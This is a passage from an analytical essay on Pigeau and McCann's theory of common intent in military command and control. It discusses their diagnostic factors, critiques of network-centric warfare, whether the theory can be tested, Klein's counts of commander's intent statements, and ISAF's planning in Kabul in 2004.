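Pigeau and McCann consider such collective obstruction rare in armed forces, except perhaps before a mutiny, but they expect individuals to differ a good deal in commitment. They compare commitment with the energy that any emergent order needs, such as the heat that drives currents in warm water. The comparison is loose, but it illustrates that interpreting an intent takes effort. A commander explaining the mission therefore also has to persuade people that the effort is worthwhile.

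### Diagnosing a group of subordinates

Pigeau and McCann combine the three factors in a table that a commander could use to judge how easily a group will come to share intent. Each factor is at either its maximum or its minimum, which gives eight combinations. The potential for common intent is greatest when all three are at their maximum, and the commander will struggle to get any action at all when all three are at their minimum. These four of the six combinations in between show more about how the factors interact.

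| Shared knowledge | Reasoning ability | Commitment | What Pigeau and McCann expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Wasted potential, perhaps because of poor leadership |
| High | Low | High | Some potential, but the commander must rely on very detailed plans and explanations |
| Low | High | High | Good potential if guiding principles exist; otherwise subordinates may choose unacceptable solutions |
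| Low | Low | High | Dangerous: zeal may lead to chaos and unacceptable solutions |

The work-to-rule belongs in the top row. The row below it describes a loyal, well-informed unit that cannot improvise, so detailed orders are a sensible choice for it, whatever one thinks of mission command. The bottom row describes a committed group that does not know the limits on its actions and cannot work them out. Commitment helps a group that knows those limits, but this group will do more harm the harder it tries, and more than an indifferent group with the same failings.

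The row with low knowledge but good reasoning and commitment exposes a flaw in the scheme. Pigeau and McCann define shared knowledge to include the guiding principles, yet in this row they assume minimal knowledge and then ask whether subordinates share the principles. They seem to be treating knowledge of the objective and knowledge of the principles as two factors. Separating them would give sixteen rows, but would probably be worthwhile because a commander has to deal with the two kinds of ignorance in very different ways.

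### Saying what not to do

A commander can explain the objective again if subordinates are unsure of it. Pigeau and McCann argue that a commander who doubts that subordinates share the guiding principles must also tell them in the order what not to do, which can take far longer because unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones. For example, if there are 1,000 possible solutions and each of three limits rules out half of those remaining, 125 are acceptable and 875 must be forbidden.

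Nobody would write 875 prohibitions, of course. A commander can exclude whole groups of solutions in a sentence, for instance by ordering a company to obey the rules of engagement and to make no payments to armed men. But such a prohibition needs interpreting, as the line about tolls would have, and the commander doubts that these readers share the principles they would need to interpret it. A long list is slow to write and hard to remember, while a short one leaves the doubts largely where they were. (Anyone who writes orders for software meets the same difficulty.)

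Either way, the list covers only the dangers that the commander has thought of. A commander who relies on such a list instead of implicit intent has moved back towards explicit control, which is brittle. This is sometimes unavoidable, for example when a company arrives from a foreign army that the commander has never worked with. Pigeau and McCann suggest that disagreement about which solutions are acceptable is one of the main reasons coalition operations are so difficult. That is plausible, but coalitions also have to cope with different languages, incompatible radios and governments with different aims, and the chapter gives no evidence on the relative importance of these problems.

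### Why common intent is never complete

Complete common intent would require every member of a unit to match the commander in knowledge, principles, reasoning ability and commitment. Pigeau and McCann think only a unit of clones could reach this ideal. Armed forces deliberately recruit and train people for different jobs, so no real unit comes close to it.

Commanders make up for a lack of shared implicit intent with explicit control. They spend longer explaining their intent, choose their teams, match tasks to people, and can rely more on rank and the chain of command when they need to be directive. But Pigeau and McCann argue that differences in background and skill also produce solutions that a uniform group would miss, citing *The Wisdom of Crowds*, in which the journalist James Surowiecki reviews research in favour of diverse groups. So a commander has to weigh the similarity that helps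 a team act together against the diversity that helps it find the best course of action.

Pigeau and McCann place C2 organisations on a line from centralised, where people share mostly explicit intent, to decentralised, where they share mostly implicit intent. Common intent increases towards the decentralised end, because commander and subordinates there share more knowledge, reasoning and commitment. However, Pigeau and McCann put the best region for a force in the middle, and they warn that a mission relying too much on emergent behaviour may become chaotic.

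This is probably because a force can be decentralised in two senses. Its commanders may leave subordinates free to decide, and its members may share enough implicit intent to use that freedom well. The line assumes that the two go together. Chaos is a risk when they do not, for instance when a commander who admires mission command gives wide freedom to a force that has never trained for it. Pigeau and McCann do recognise that outside pressures, such as political sensitivity and society's tolerance of casualties, also influence how much freedom a force allows. Their advice on mission command, that a force should move as far towards decentralisation as it can without losing efficiency, is consistent with this reading.

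### What a network does not supply

Pigeau and McCann used the model to argue against network-centric warfare, a popular American concept of the late 1990s. The idea was that forces that share information over a network can co-ordinate themselves. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, lists the tenets that the US Defense Department reported to Congress in 2001. Under these tenets, a well-networked force shares information better, sharing improves everyone's awareness of the situation, shared awareness allows units to synchronise their own actions, and the mission becomes dramatically more effective as a result. Canada adopted its own version, called network-enabled operations.

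Pigeau and McCann object that accurate information is only one of the conditions for this kind of co-ordination. A network leads to effectiveness only if people already know which solutions are acceptable, can analyse a situation and decide about equally well, and are as committed as they should be. Pigeau and McCann call these assumptions unwarranted. They quote the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who describes a network as "a moral relationship of trust" among people with shared informal norms. Connected terminals are not enough to make a network in this sense. In their model, a network can improve part of one factor, shared knowledge. For example, it can show a lieutenant where every other patrol is, but not whether she may pay a toll.

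This is a strong objection to the tenets as AFCEA lists them, and to anyone who buys equipment expecting the rest to follow. It is less fair to the concept's more careful advocates. *Network Centric Warfare* begins its definition by describing the concept as a matter of "human and organizational behavior". Stewart notes that David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two of the concept's best-known proponents, do not recommend that forces synchronise themselves unless the necessary conditions hold. Those conditions include competence at every level and trust, which overlap with Pigeau and McCann's factors.

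The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis and how much evidence each side had. Allan English, Richard Gimblett and Howard Coombs argue in *Networked Operations and Transformation* that networked operations rest on "largely untested assumptions", which armed forces should validate before they reorganise around them. Pigeau and McCann's alternative could be said to rest on untested assumptions too, since they admit that they asserted their three factors without empirical justification.

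### Shifting between decentralised and centralised command

A network also makes it easier for a headquarters to take decisions back from its subordinates. Stewart uses the 2006 model to ask whether a force can do this briefly and then return to normal. Commanders seem to want this ability. Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, who commanded the British contingent in Iraq in 2003, wrote that he might need to command certain assets centrally on one day and not on another.

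Stewart assumes that a force needs a minimum of common intent, below which the risk of inappropriate or unco-ordinated action becomes unacceptable. Stewart defines a force's equilibrium as the degree of centralisation for which its training, structure, culture and equipment have prepared it, and its elasticity as its capacity to move away from that point temporarily.

In the first case, a decentralised force trained for combat has to switch to peace support. Its explicit intent stays the same, but much of its implicit intent no longer applies, because its members have learned how to fight and know little about stabilising a town. Common intent falls below the minimum. The force can make up the loss through "reachback", using communication links to get more direction from headquarters, but this makes it more centralised. Stewart thinks the force can sustain this only for a time, because headquarters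 is overloaded and subordinates who are used to deciding for themselves lose motivation. If it lasts too long, they may stop believing in their own freedom of action.

In the other two cases, a sudden opportunity makes existing orders irrelevant. The cases differ only in the kind of force that responds. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the minimum is 10 units of common intent.

- A decentralised force has 4 units of explicit intent, 8 of relevant implicit intent, and 5 more of implicit intent in reserve. The opportunity reduces its explicit intent to 1, which leaves 9. By drawing 3 units from the reserve, it returns to 12 and can act.
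- A centralised force has 10 units of explicit intent, 2 of implicit intent, and 1 in reserve. The opportunity reduces its explicit intent to 3, which leaves 5. Even with the whole reserve it reaches only 6, and it has to wait for new orders.

Stewart concludes that decentralised forces are more elastic because they can centralise for a while when they have to, whereas a centralised force cannot suddenly decentralise. This is his main defence of mission command now that technology allows close control from a distance.

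That elasticity is hard to achieve. A force has to train for years, promote those who show initiative and tolerate their honest mistakes. A country that conscripts large numbers in an emergency can probably manage only centralised command. As evidence, Stewart cites the British Army, whose 1935 regulations contained doctrine that a modern advocate of manoeuvre might admire, but which was mostly slow and rigid in the Second World War. Field Marshal Slim's Fourteenth Army, by contrast, learned over time to act on his intention without asking first. Stewart also worries that centralising a normally decentralised force can damage trust, and recommends practising the change in training and explaining the reason for it in the orders.

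Stewart's account of how forces differ is convincing, but it simplifies common intent by treating it as a sum, so that more explicit intent can replace missing implicit intent unit for unit. The model he borrows gives reasons to doubt this. If implicit intent supplies the walls, a headquarters that tries to replace it has to spell out what not to do, which is slow and uncertain work. A combat unit new to peace support can call home for an answer about the crowd in front of it, but it will have to call again about the next crowd unless it has learned something about crowds in the meantime. Stewart expects such a force to begin rebuilding its implicit intent almost at once, and his first case depends on this because the force cannot keep calling home indefinitely.

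## Whether the theory can be tested

Pigeau and McCann's advice to commanders and Stewart's defence of mission command both assume that a force co-ordinates better when its members share more intent. To test this, researchers need to measure how much intent a force shares without relying on how well it performed. In their chapter of Stouffer and Farley's book, David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski value the theory for the importance it gives to human understanding, but they found no established method of studying common intent.

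### The danger of circularity

Bryant and colleagues ask whether the theory amounts to saying that common intent is essential to effective C2 because it enhances C2. If C2 is, as the theory defines it, the establishment of common intent, a force that establishes more of it has better C2 whatever happens in the field, so no observation could count against the claim that common intent improves C2.

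Pigeau and McCann say that the purpose of common intent is co-ordinated action, but they define the two separately, so whether one leads to the other is an empirical question. The answer becomes circular only when somebody infers common intent from the co-ordination it is meant to explain. Suppose two battalions advance on either side of a valley, and one keeps pace with its neighbours while the other gets lost. An inspector who concludes from the map alone that only the first battalion had common intent has merely restated the result. If he had questioned the officers of both battalions the night before, he could begin to explain it.

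Pigeau and McCann also believe that common intent is necessary for co-ordinated action. One clear case of co-ordination without common intent would refute this, but such a case would be hard to find, because soldiers who obey the same order share a little explicit intent. The weaker claim that more common intent brings better co-ordination is easier to test.

### Can anyone separate the layers?

The intent pyramid is also hard to test. Bryant and colleagues found no prior evidence for its proportions, and they doubt that researchers can assign a belief to a single layer. People bring their culture's expectations to the armed forces they create, and the culture's members and institutions, including its armed forces, change the culture in turn.

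A soldier who believes that a wounded enemy deserves treatment may have learned this at home, in a lecture on the law of war, or from a sergeant she admired, and very likely from all three. Testing the theory's claim that the lower layers are harder to change requires assigning such beliefs to a layer, which is difficult when they have several sources. A researcher who calls a belief "cultural" because the soldier will not give it up is assuming the claim instead of testing it.

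Researchers could get around this by comparing groups instead of sorting beliefs. If the pyramid is right, two regiments from the same country should differ less in their basic values than two regiments from different countries with the same training. Bryant and colleagues also raise the possibility of dividing implicit intent by kind (knowledge, attitudes, beliefs and values) instead of by where people acquired it. This would remove the pyramid's most distinctive feature, but psychologists already have ways of measuring attitudes and values.

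### What construct validity would require

A construct, such as anxiety, is something psychologists cannot observe directly and have to infer from what people say and do. A measure has construct validity if it tracks the construct, and researchers judge this largely by whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. For example, people should score higher on an anxiety questionnaire in a dentist's waiting room than at home, and their scores should fall after a treatment that calms them down.

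To measure common intent, researchers would first have to agree on what it includes. People who do well on some items in a test of a single construct should tend to do well on the rest. Bryant and colleagues call this consistency necessary but not sufficient. It may not even be the right requirement here, because Pigeau and McCann's three factors can vary independently, as in their example of a committed group that knows little and reasons badly. Averaging the three factors into a single score would give this dangerous group about the same result as one that is well informed but reasons badly and does not care about the mission. Bryant and colleagues ask for a measure with as many dimensions as the construct has, which here probably means at least three scores.

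The measures must also be independent of one another. Psychologists often measure two constructs by two methods and look at the correlations, which measure, from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose researchers use both questionnaires and observers' ratings to measure common intent and morale in forty platoons. The figures below are invented.

| Pair of measures | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
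|---|---|---|
| Common intent by questionnaire and by observers | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Common intent and morale, both by questionnaire | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Common intent and morale, both by observers | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the reassuring column, two methods give similar results for common intent, and both distinguish it from morale. In the other column, the questionnaire probably measures little more than how content people were when they filled it in. Bryant and colleagues add that researchers should no longer rely on reading such tables by eye, and recommend factor analysis, a statistical method for estimating how far a few underlying variables account for a larger set of scores.

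A valid measure should also show the group differences that the theory predicts. A company that has trained together for a year should share more intent with its commander than one assembled last week, and a national force should usually share more than a coalition. But these groups also differ in other ways, so the company that trained together might score higher because its soldiers are better or friendlier.

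Researchers could test the theory by randomly assigning platoons either to a long question-and-answer session after their orders or to the same amount of time working beside the commander. On Pigeau and McCann's account, the session should mainly improve a platoon's grasp of explicit intent, and working beside the commander should mainly improve its grasp of implicit intent. If the two groups improved equally on both, the distinction between explicit and implicit intent would look less useful.

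A failed prediction would not by itself show that the theory is wrong, because the experiment may have been flawed or the measure may have missed the construct. This is true of all psychology, but it is a particular problem for a theory without an accepted measure, since its defenders can always blame the measure. Bryant and colleagues require new data from anyone who reinterprets a measure after a failed prediction.

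Bryant and colleagues acknowledge the practical obstacles. Mission success is a poor measure of the quality of a commander's intent because it also depends on the enemy, the intelligence and the relative strength of the forces. Expert ratings avoid this problem, but experts disagree about what makes a good plan. Bryant and colleagues also suggest looking for behaviour that reliably accompanies misunderstanding, though researchers would first have to identify it. They still think that researchers can validate common intent, preferably by working with serving personnel. Some researchers had already begun trying to measure it, including Farrell (2004) in *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning*. Pigeau and McCann themselves, in their foreword to Stouffer and Farley, call intent one of the most difficult psychological concepts to study, and they leave open whether researchers should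 study it in individuals or in groups.

### Shared mental models

Several concepts related to common intent have been studied more, and a new measure is worth developing only if it does something that existing measures cannot. The closest of these concepts is the shared mental model, the common picture that team members have of their equipment, their task and one another's roles. In a ship's operations room, for instance, an operator who knows what a colleague will need next can pass on the information before the colleague asks. Pigeau and McCann accept that much evidence supports the theory of shared mental models.

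Researchers can also measure mental models. They use surveys and interviews to find out what people know. To see how people organise that knowledge, they can ask each team member to sort cards naming tasks or equipment into piles, then compare the piles. Bryant and colleagues think researchers could adapt these techniques to common intent.

They see the main difference as one of scope. Studies of team mental models usually deal with narrow tasks and procedures, while common intent also covers the purpose of a mission and the limits on how people may pursue it. Pigeau and McCann add the ability to reason and the will to act. Researchers could test whether these additions help to predict how well a team co-ordinates, beyond what they can predict from how far its members' mental models agree. If the additions do not help, common intent is a broader name for something psychologists already measure.

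### Common ground and tacit knowledge

Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, and his colleagues showed how people build common ground as they talk. One person presents a message, and the other shows that they have understood it or asks for clarification, until both believe that the message has been understood. People also adapt what they say to the listener. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* extends this account to joint activity in general, on the grounds that conversation is itself a small-scale form of co-ordination, in which people take turns and stay on a subject without a script or an outside leader.

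Common ground consists of things that people know they share, whereas the definition of common intent does not require that knowledge. Two company commanders may both understand that their colonel would accept a day's delay to save a bridge. Their intents then overlap with his and with each other's, but if neither knows that the other has understood, each may waste time guarding against the other's haste. Common ground is the weaker idea in another respect, because it does not require a common aim. Two enemy officers arranging a truce, for example, need a good deal of common ground even though they have very little common intent.

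Common ground also suggests ways to measure communication, such as counting requests for clarification. These measures need careful interpretation in an army, where a platoon may ask few questions because it has understood everything or because it is afraid to question its commander.

Tacit knowledge resembles implicit intent, but an individual can have it without sharing it. If only one person in a company can read a trail, that skill adds nothing to common intent as Pigeau and McCann define it. Bryant and colleagues also mention embedded knowledge, which a team possesses as a whole, so that it acts as though it knew more than all its members put together. This is hard to fit into a theory based on overlap in what members know. A team with a tracker, a medic and an interpreter does well because its members know different things, and a measure that counted only their shared knowledge would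 leave out much of the reason for its success.

### The command concept and its six battles

The related idea closest to military practice comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Command Concepts*, Builder, Bankes and Nordin (1999) define a command concept as a commander's vision of a coming operation that informs his decisions during it. It covers the timing, the ground, the enemy's likely actions and aims, and what the commander's own forces should be able to do. It also includes the signs that the concept is failing and a plan for responding if it does. Ideally, the concept is sound enough, and the commander conveys it fully enough, that he could leave the battlefield before the fighting began without affecting the outcome.

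This idea is more specific than common intent, particularly about what would prove the commander wrong. It covers values in less detail and leaves them in the background, as part of the doctrine, training and common knowledge of the time. Researchers could check one of its consequences by counting radio messages during a battle. Subordinates who understand a sound concept need to report only what would change it, so heavy radio traffic should be a sign that the concept has failed. This measure would be imperfect, since units in serious trouble talk more whatever the cause.

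Builder and colleagues instead examined six battles, mostly through published histories.

| Battle | Commander | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sedan, 1940 | Guderian | He relied on his subordinates' tactical skill and went to the decisive point himself because his C2 system could not keep him informed. |
| Midway, 1942 | Nimitz | Near-ideal concept; little need for messages between him and his subordinates |
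| Market-Garden, 1944 | Montgomery | Clearly expressed but unsound |
| Inchon, 1950 | MacArthur | Near-ideal concept, carried out almost without a C2 system |
| Ia Drang, 1965 | Moore | Failed concept, which a very capable C2 system could not rescue |
| Desert Storm, 1991 | Schwarzkopf | Adequate concept; the C2 system showed him that the Iraqis were collapsing early |

Market-Garden is the most useful of these cases for the theory of common intent. The Allies tried to seize a series of bridges with airborne troops and open a way across the Rhine at Arnhem. Builder and colleagues write that all the key leaders understood Montgomery's intent well. But the plan depended on weak German resistance, and Montgomery had rejected intelligence that armoured units were moving into the area. Only 2,163 of the men who jumped into Arnhem got back across the river. So commanders can share an intent widely,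 at least its explicit part, and still fail badly. Pigeau and McCann allow for this when they say that common intent does not guarantee the right action. The case also shows why researchers should not infer common intent from victory.

The six battles are a weak test of the command concept, however. Builder and colleagues chose them partly out of personal interest. For each battle they wrote an ideal concept, which they define as what the commander would have had to tell his subordinates for them to do what the battle actually required. Nobody can write such a statement until the battle is over, when it is easy to find a sound idea behind a victory. They also applied the method unevenly. Their ideal concept for Market-Garden assumes that the weather and the enemy were as expected, which they were not. In one chapter they list Sedan among the battles with a "fully articulated" concept, but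 their summary says that Guderian had no clearly expressed one.

If the summary is right, Sedan was a great success without an expressed concept, which should count against the theory. Builder and colleagues attribute the success to doctrine and training. Pigeau and McCann could say that implicit intent made up for what Guderian left unstated. That explanation fits the case rather well, but a theory gains little support from a result it can accommodate after the event. Builder and colleagues do not count failures against their idea either. They write that battles in which the concept was unsound, or in which nobody shared it, emphasise the idea's importance rather than refute it.

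The historical analysis was intended as a preliminary check on whether anything obvious in modern military history refuted the idea, before investing in more research. The proposed next step was to interview living commanders. Bryant and colleagues call the analysis subjective but still count it as some validation, which seems generous.

### The concession and the reply

Pigeau and McCann anticipated much of this criticism at the end of their 2006 chapter. They expected soldiers to complain that too much analysis gets in the way of commanding, and scientists to find the framework imprecise. They conceded that they had "only asserted, without empirical justification" that the three factors are necessary for common intent, and had merely hinted at how explicit control and emergent behaviour work.

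They reply that both complaints have merit but wrongly assume that only complete knowledge can advance a field. They argue that even incomplete theories make a subject clearer, and they offer theirs to start a debate among soldiers and encourage rigorous experiments.

This answers the soldiers well but the scientists only in part, because a theory can be incomplete without being untested. The theory of shared mental models is incomplete because, as Pigeau and McCann point out, it neglects differences in reasoning ability, but a great deal of evidence supports it. Common intent covers more and has been through fewer tests. Still, a chapter that proposes a theory can reasonably end with a call for experiments, provided that somebody carries them out.

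Students at the Canadian Forces College have applied the framework without waiting for experiments. Day observes that no theory of C2 has won general acceptance and that any of several could serve as a basis for evaluating C2 systems. He prefers Pigeau and McCann's because it concentrates on people and because its Canadian origin makes it consistent with the country's culture, values and military ethos. He then uses it to evaluate Canadian doctrine and Canada Command, a headquarters that began work in February 2006. Lieutenant-Colonel Denis O'Reilly, in *The Future of Command and Control in the Canadian Forces*, adopts the framework's definitions of command and of control for clarity, and thinks the conduct of past commanders reinforces the view that command is a creative human act. He sensibly adds that too many things affect command for military history to prove fixed principles.

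RAND's idea has had a similar reception. *Some Fundamental Concepts of C2 in Contested Environments*, an article on an American military website, treats developing, transmitting and executing the command concept as the essence of C2.

Day had good reason to want one set of terms across Canadian doctrine, and for that purpose a definition only needs to be clear and useful. But he also proposes to build all of that doctrine on the framework, so it matters whether shared intent has the effects that Pigeau and McCann expect. His proposal could have provided a test. Canada Command was one of four new operational commands, and if one of them had adopted the framework before the others, researchers could have compared how well its units understood their commanders before and after the change. The comparison would have been rough because the four commands had different jobs.

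## What commanders report and what their orders contain

Researchers who cannot run such a comparison can ask commanders how they convey their intent, read the orders they write, or study an operation afterwards. All three approaches have produced some evidence on how forces share intent in practice.

### How much effort commanders spend on explaining

For a 2004 Swedish Defence Research Agency report, Peder Beausang interviewed 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders with experience of leading coalition operations. He asked each of them to graph the effort they put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Pigeau and McCann, who summarise the results in *The Operational Art*, write that most of the commanders spent considerable effort in the first four to six months and much less towards the end. The graphs had much the same general shape, though the commanders differed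 over how steeply the effort fell and whether they had needed another burst of it later.

Pigeau and McCann point out that the commanders felt they could relax without putting the mission at risk. They suggest that the commanders had become more confident that subordinates, when on their own, would correctly infer the whole intent, including the unstated part. In a note they offer two possible reasons. The commanders may have been learning what their subordinates could and could not do, and the subordinates may have been learning from their commanders which solutions were acceptable. Only the subordinates' learning would increase the implicit intent that the two sides share. If only the commanders were learning, they would be judging their subordinates' existing understanding more accurately.

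Other explanations fit the same graph. The work may have become routine, so there was less to explain. The commanders may have been tired, or busy preparing to hand over. They may have remembered the opening months as harder than they were, because everything was new then.

The effort also measures how much a commander is explaining at a given time, not how much subordinates have already been told. Suppose a commander spends 8 hours a week on explanation for the first 20 weeks and 2 hours a week for the remaining 32. Subordinates have received 160 hours of explanation by week 20 and 224 by the end of the year. They have more explicit guidance in the last month than in any earlier one, as long as it still applies. A force can therefore rely on explicit intent all year even as the commander's effort falls.

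Researchers could separate the explanations by looking at what happens when something changes during an operation.

| Explanation for the fall in effort | If new subordinates take over the same task | If the same subordinates get a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in subordinates | Effort rises again | Effort stays fairly low |
| Routine | Effort rises a little | Effort rises again |
| Fatigue | Effort stays low | Effort stays low |

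A single line covering twelve months cannot show whether Pigeau and McCann's explanation is right, because subordinates gain experience, the task becomes familiar and the commander gets tired at the same time. It would help to know what prompted the later burst of effort that some commanders thought necessary. The arrival of fresh troops would favour Pigeau and McCann's explanation, while a change of mission would suggest that effort had fallen because the task became routine. The formation commander told Stewart that he eased his supervision once he trusted his units, which gives their explanation some separate support, but he was describing one campaign.

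Later in the chapter, Pigeau and McCann cite the study as showing that commanders explain more to compensate for differences in subordinates' knowledge, reasoning ability and commitment. The graphs don't support so strong a claim, because Beausang's commanders compared early months with late ones rather than mixed groups of subordinates with uniform ones.

Interviews are still the best source for some things. No order or log would have recorded that the commanders felt safe relaxing. But a commander who believes that subordinates understand may be wrong, and nobody in this study asked the subordinates whether they did.

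More recent studies have used similar methods to investigate mission command. Nilsson (2021), in *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context*, surveyed Swedish Army officers about what helps and hinders mission command, and found that using it is not straightforward. NATO made mission command its overarching philosophy in 2022. For *Multinational Mission Command* (2025), researchers then interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders and concluded that the alliance's commanders lack some of the means the literature recommends for practicing it. Interviews can reveal such gaps between doctrine and practice.

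### What intent statements say

Written orders don't depend on anyone's memory, but Canadian operation orders had no separate intent paragraph before the early 2000s, according to *Short Bursts*, a commentary on a Canadian government website. The 1939 and 1949 editions of a training pamphlet on orders listed five headings: information, intention, method, administrative arrangements and intercommunication. The intention paragraph was the forerunner of today's mission statement. So the Army's 1996 manual required subordinates to understand their commander's intent some years before orders had a paragraph for it.

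Stewart and the Marine Corps Association both support the modern intent statement by quoting Field Marshal Slim's remarks on writing the intention himself. But Slim was probably talking about the older intention paragraph, which stated the mission. His advice that commanders should personally write the most important words applies to both.

The Marine Corps article, first published in 2001, gives a sample statement for a fictional war. The purpose is to restore Blueland's border. The method is to move through gaps in the enemy's positions and attack two named armoured brigades and two artillery regiments. In the end state, the enemy's Northern Operations Group is defeated and friendly forces stand along the border, ready to continue into enemy territory "if directed".

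A battalion commander who sees an enemy column escaping across the border can infer from the statement's last two words that he needs permission to pursue it. The statement does not specify how many casualties the operation is worth or what to do about a village in one of the gaps. It also does not define "defeated", though the article advises commanders to explain such words.

The article also lists faults that a Marine Corps training staff had observed in real statements. Some ran to several pages, others described what units should do and how but not why, and some commanders had left the writing to their staffs. The article gives no figures, but Gary Klein, an American researcher on decision-making, had already produced some by analysing 35 intent statements from US Army brigade and battalion exercises.

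Stewart's *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (*Canadian Military Journal*, 2009) discusses Klein's counts and compares studies dating from 1993 to 2003. The website Line of Sight reposted the article on 5 December 2022, so some copies carry that date.

Klein and his colleagues worked with seven experienced officers to identify the kinds of information in the statements. Klein then divided the statements into short blocks, each expressing one idea, and assigned every block to one of seven categories. Of the 35 statements, 34 described the desired outcome. Only eight gave any information about the higher-level goals that the mission served, although US Army practice was for commanders to understand the plan two levels up. More than a third of the content concerned the plan itself, which Klein thought unnecessary because the plan appears elsewhere in the order.

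Stewart compares these results with two surveys. P.J. Murphy asked 76 members of the Australian Defence Force to rate the importance of Klein's categories, with the mission objective added as a separate category. J.J. Molloy and colleagues asked 103 British service members, nearly all from the army, to list for themselves what an intent statement should include and rank the items. Stewart ranked Klein's categories by the number of statements in which each appeared, and matched the British answers to those categories as closely as he could.

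| Component of the statement | Australian ratings | US statements | British rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission objective | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Picture of the desired outcome | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher-level purpose | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Sequence of the plan | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Key decisions | 5 | 6 | – |
| Constraints | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Reasons for the plan | 7 | 4 | – |
| Outcomes to avoid | 8 | 8 | – |

(Klein had treated the first two components as one. The British respondents' fifth, sixth and eighth choices, which were responsibilities, timings and the main effort, have no equivalent in the other studies.)

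Stewart concludes that the British and Australian respondents valued higher-level goals and thought the details of the plan relatively unimportant in an intent statement. The ranks support only the claim about goals. The plan ranked third for the British, who put it above purpose, and fourth for the Australians. It also ranked third in the American statements. Stewart suspects that the British category for the plan was broader than Klein's, which may have raised the plan's rank. The only large difference between the countries is in how they ranked purpose.

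That difference may come from the methods. Klein counted what American officers wrote, while Murphy and Molloy asked Australians and Britons what officers ought to write. American officers might also have rated purpose highly if asked, and British officers might also omit it from their orders when they are tired. Stewart acknowledges the problem and recommends analysing British and Australian orders and surveying Americans. Klein suspected that the exercises caused the omissions, because they did not represent any activity by the division or corps above and so gave brigade commanders little higher purpose to pass on.

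A.D. Firth's survey, which Stewart also cites, is a fairer comparison because officers from both countries answered the same question. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether the task, the purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 per cent of the British chose intent. Of the Americans, 40 per cent chose intent, and the rest divided about equally between task and purpose. Since an intent statement normally includes the purpose, the difference between those two answers may not mean much. The clearer result is that about nine of the 30 Americans put the task first, while no British officer did.

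### What an omission means

These counts leave out what commanders explained elsewhere in the order, at briefings or in conversation. Many of the British respondents were unsure whether "commander's intent" meant the intent paragraph or the whole order.

The counts also cannot show why a commander left something out. Of Klein's 35 statements, 27 did not mention a higher purpose. Some of those commanders may have thought it too obvious to state, in which case it was part of their implicit intent. Others may have forgotten it or not known it. The order looks the same in every case, so a researcher would have to question the commander and the subordinates to find out why it was left out.

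The same difficulty applies to outcomes to avoid, which came last in both the American statements and the Australian ratings. Pigeau and McCann's theory gives a reason to expect this, since commanders who believe subordinates share their limits don't need to state what is unacceptable. But commanders who had never considered what might go wrong would also leave these outcomes out of their orders.

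### One solution or a boundary

Stewart is mainly interested in what commanders expect subordinates to do with explicit intent. He takes his terms from Alberts and Hayes, who in 1995 arranged armies by how specific their orders were. At one end they placed the Chinese and Soviet armies, which issued frequent, detailed orders, and at the other the Israeli Army and the German Army of the Second World War, which left most decisions to subordinates. In between they placed two groups that gave subordinates objectives. "Problem solving" armies, such as the American, added substantial guidance on how to reach the objectives, while "problem bounding" armies, such as the British, gave only general guidance. Alberts and Hayes thought that problem-solving directives were often three times as detailed as problem-bounding ones.

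Stewart explains the difference by placing the intent pyramid inside Pigeau and McCann's solution space, in the corner that contains the acceptable solutions. The pyramid's volume represents everything that would satisfy the commander, and a subordinate's solution is a slice that includes the explicit tip and some of the implicit body. Every solution must therefore contain what the commander has stated, but solutions may differ in which implicit parts they include.

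In the relief operation, for example, every acceptable plan must get the trucks to the five distribution points. One company might patrol the road continuously, while another might post soldiers at the bends where an ambush is likely. A problem-bounding battalion commander would accept either plan. A problem-solving one who had patrols in mind would think the second company had misunderstood him, even though it too is keeping the road open.

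Stewart adds in a note that even explicit intent may not be binding. Nineteenth-century Prussian officers had a duty to disregard an order that no longer suited the situation. When a major excused a tactical error by saying he had treated his superior's order as if it came from the king, Prince Frederick Charles is said to have replied that the king had made him a major because he would know when not to obey. On this view, a subordinate could act correctly on implicit intent alone.

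The wording of an order does not show whether the commander is prescribing a solution or only setting limits. A commander who writes in general terms may still expect one particular plan, and one who describes a plan in detail may welcome a better one. Stewart therefore looks at how commanders judge what their subordinates do, using an American experiment in which battalion commanders assessed their company commanders' decisions. He fairly calls the evidence as a whole suggestive but not conclusive.

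He also speculates that Pigeau and McCann's view of intent as a set of solutions reflects a Canadian preference for problem bounding. If so, their framework describes some armies better than others. An officer from a problem-solving army could accept the division into explicit and implicit intent but reject the idea that implicit intent leaves subordinates a range of choices.

These differences can cause trouble in coalitions. The American general Wesley Clark believed that they contributed a great deal to his well-known dispute with the British commander in Kosovo, Lieutenant General Sir Michael Jackson. Another general told British researchers that using mission command with people who do not understand it would probably produce chaos, and that coalitions therefore tend to fall back on detailed orders.

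### Building common intent in Kabul, 2004

The NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan could not rely on detailed orders when it dealt with civilian agencies, because it had no authority over them. In *The Operational Art*, Howard Coombs and General Rick Hillier, who commanded ISAF during its fifth rotation in 2004, describe how Hillier's staff tried to create common intent among the Afghan government, the soldiers and the aid organisations.

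President Hamid Karzai, then head of the transitional government, had told ISAF that the many governments and organisations working in the country were not acting together. He was also worried about threats to the new national army, the shortage of educated people and the need to publicise the government's work. Hillier's staff decided to address the lack of unity first. A Canadian-led planning team read the mandates of all the major organisations, listed their objectives, and combined them into a single plan with one national goal. The plan set short-, medium- and long-term objectives for each of five strands: security, governance, the rule of law, social and human capital, and the economy and infrastructure.

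The team presented this plan, which became known as the Investment Management Framework, to the transitional government, the United Nations mission and others. Coombs and Hillier report that it was generally accepted. ISAF officers then helped the government write parts of it, eventually about 40 per cent, into its national programmes.

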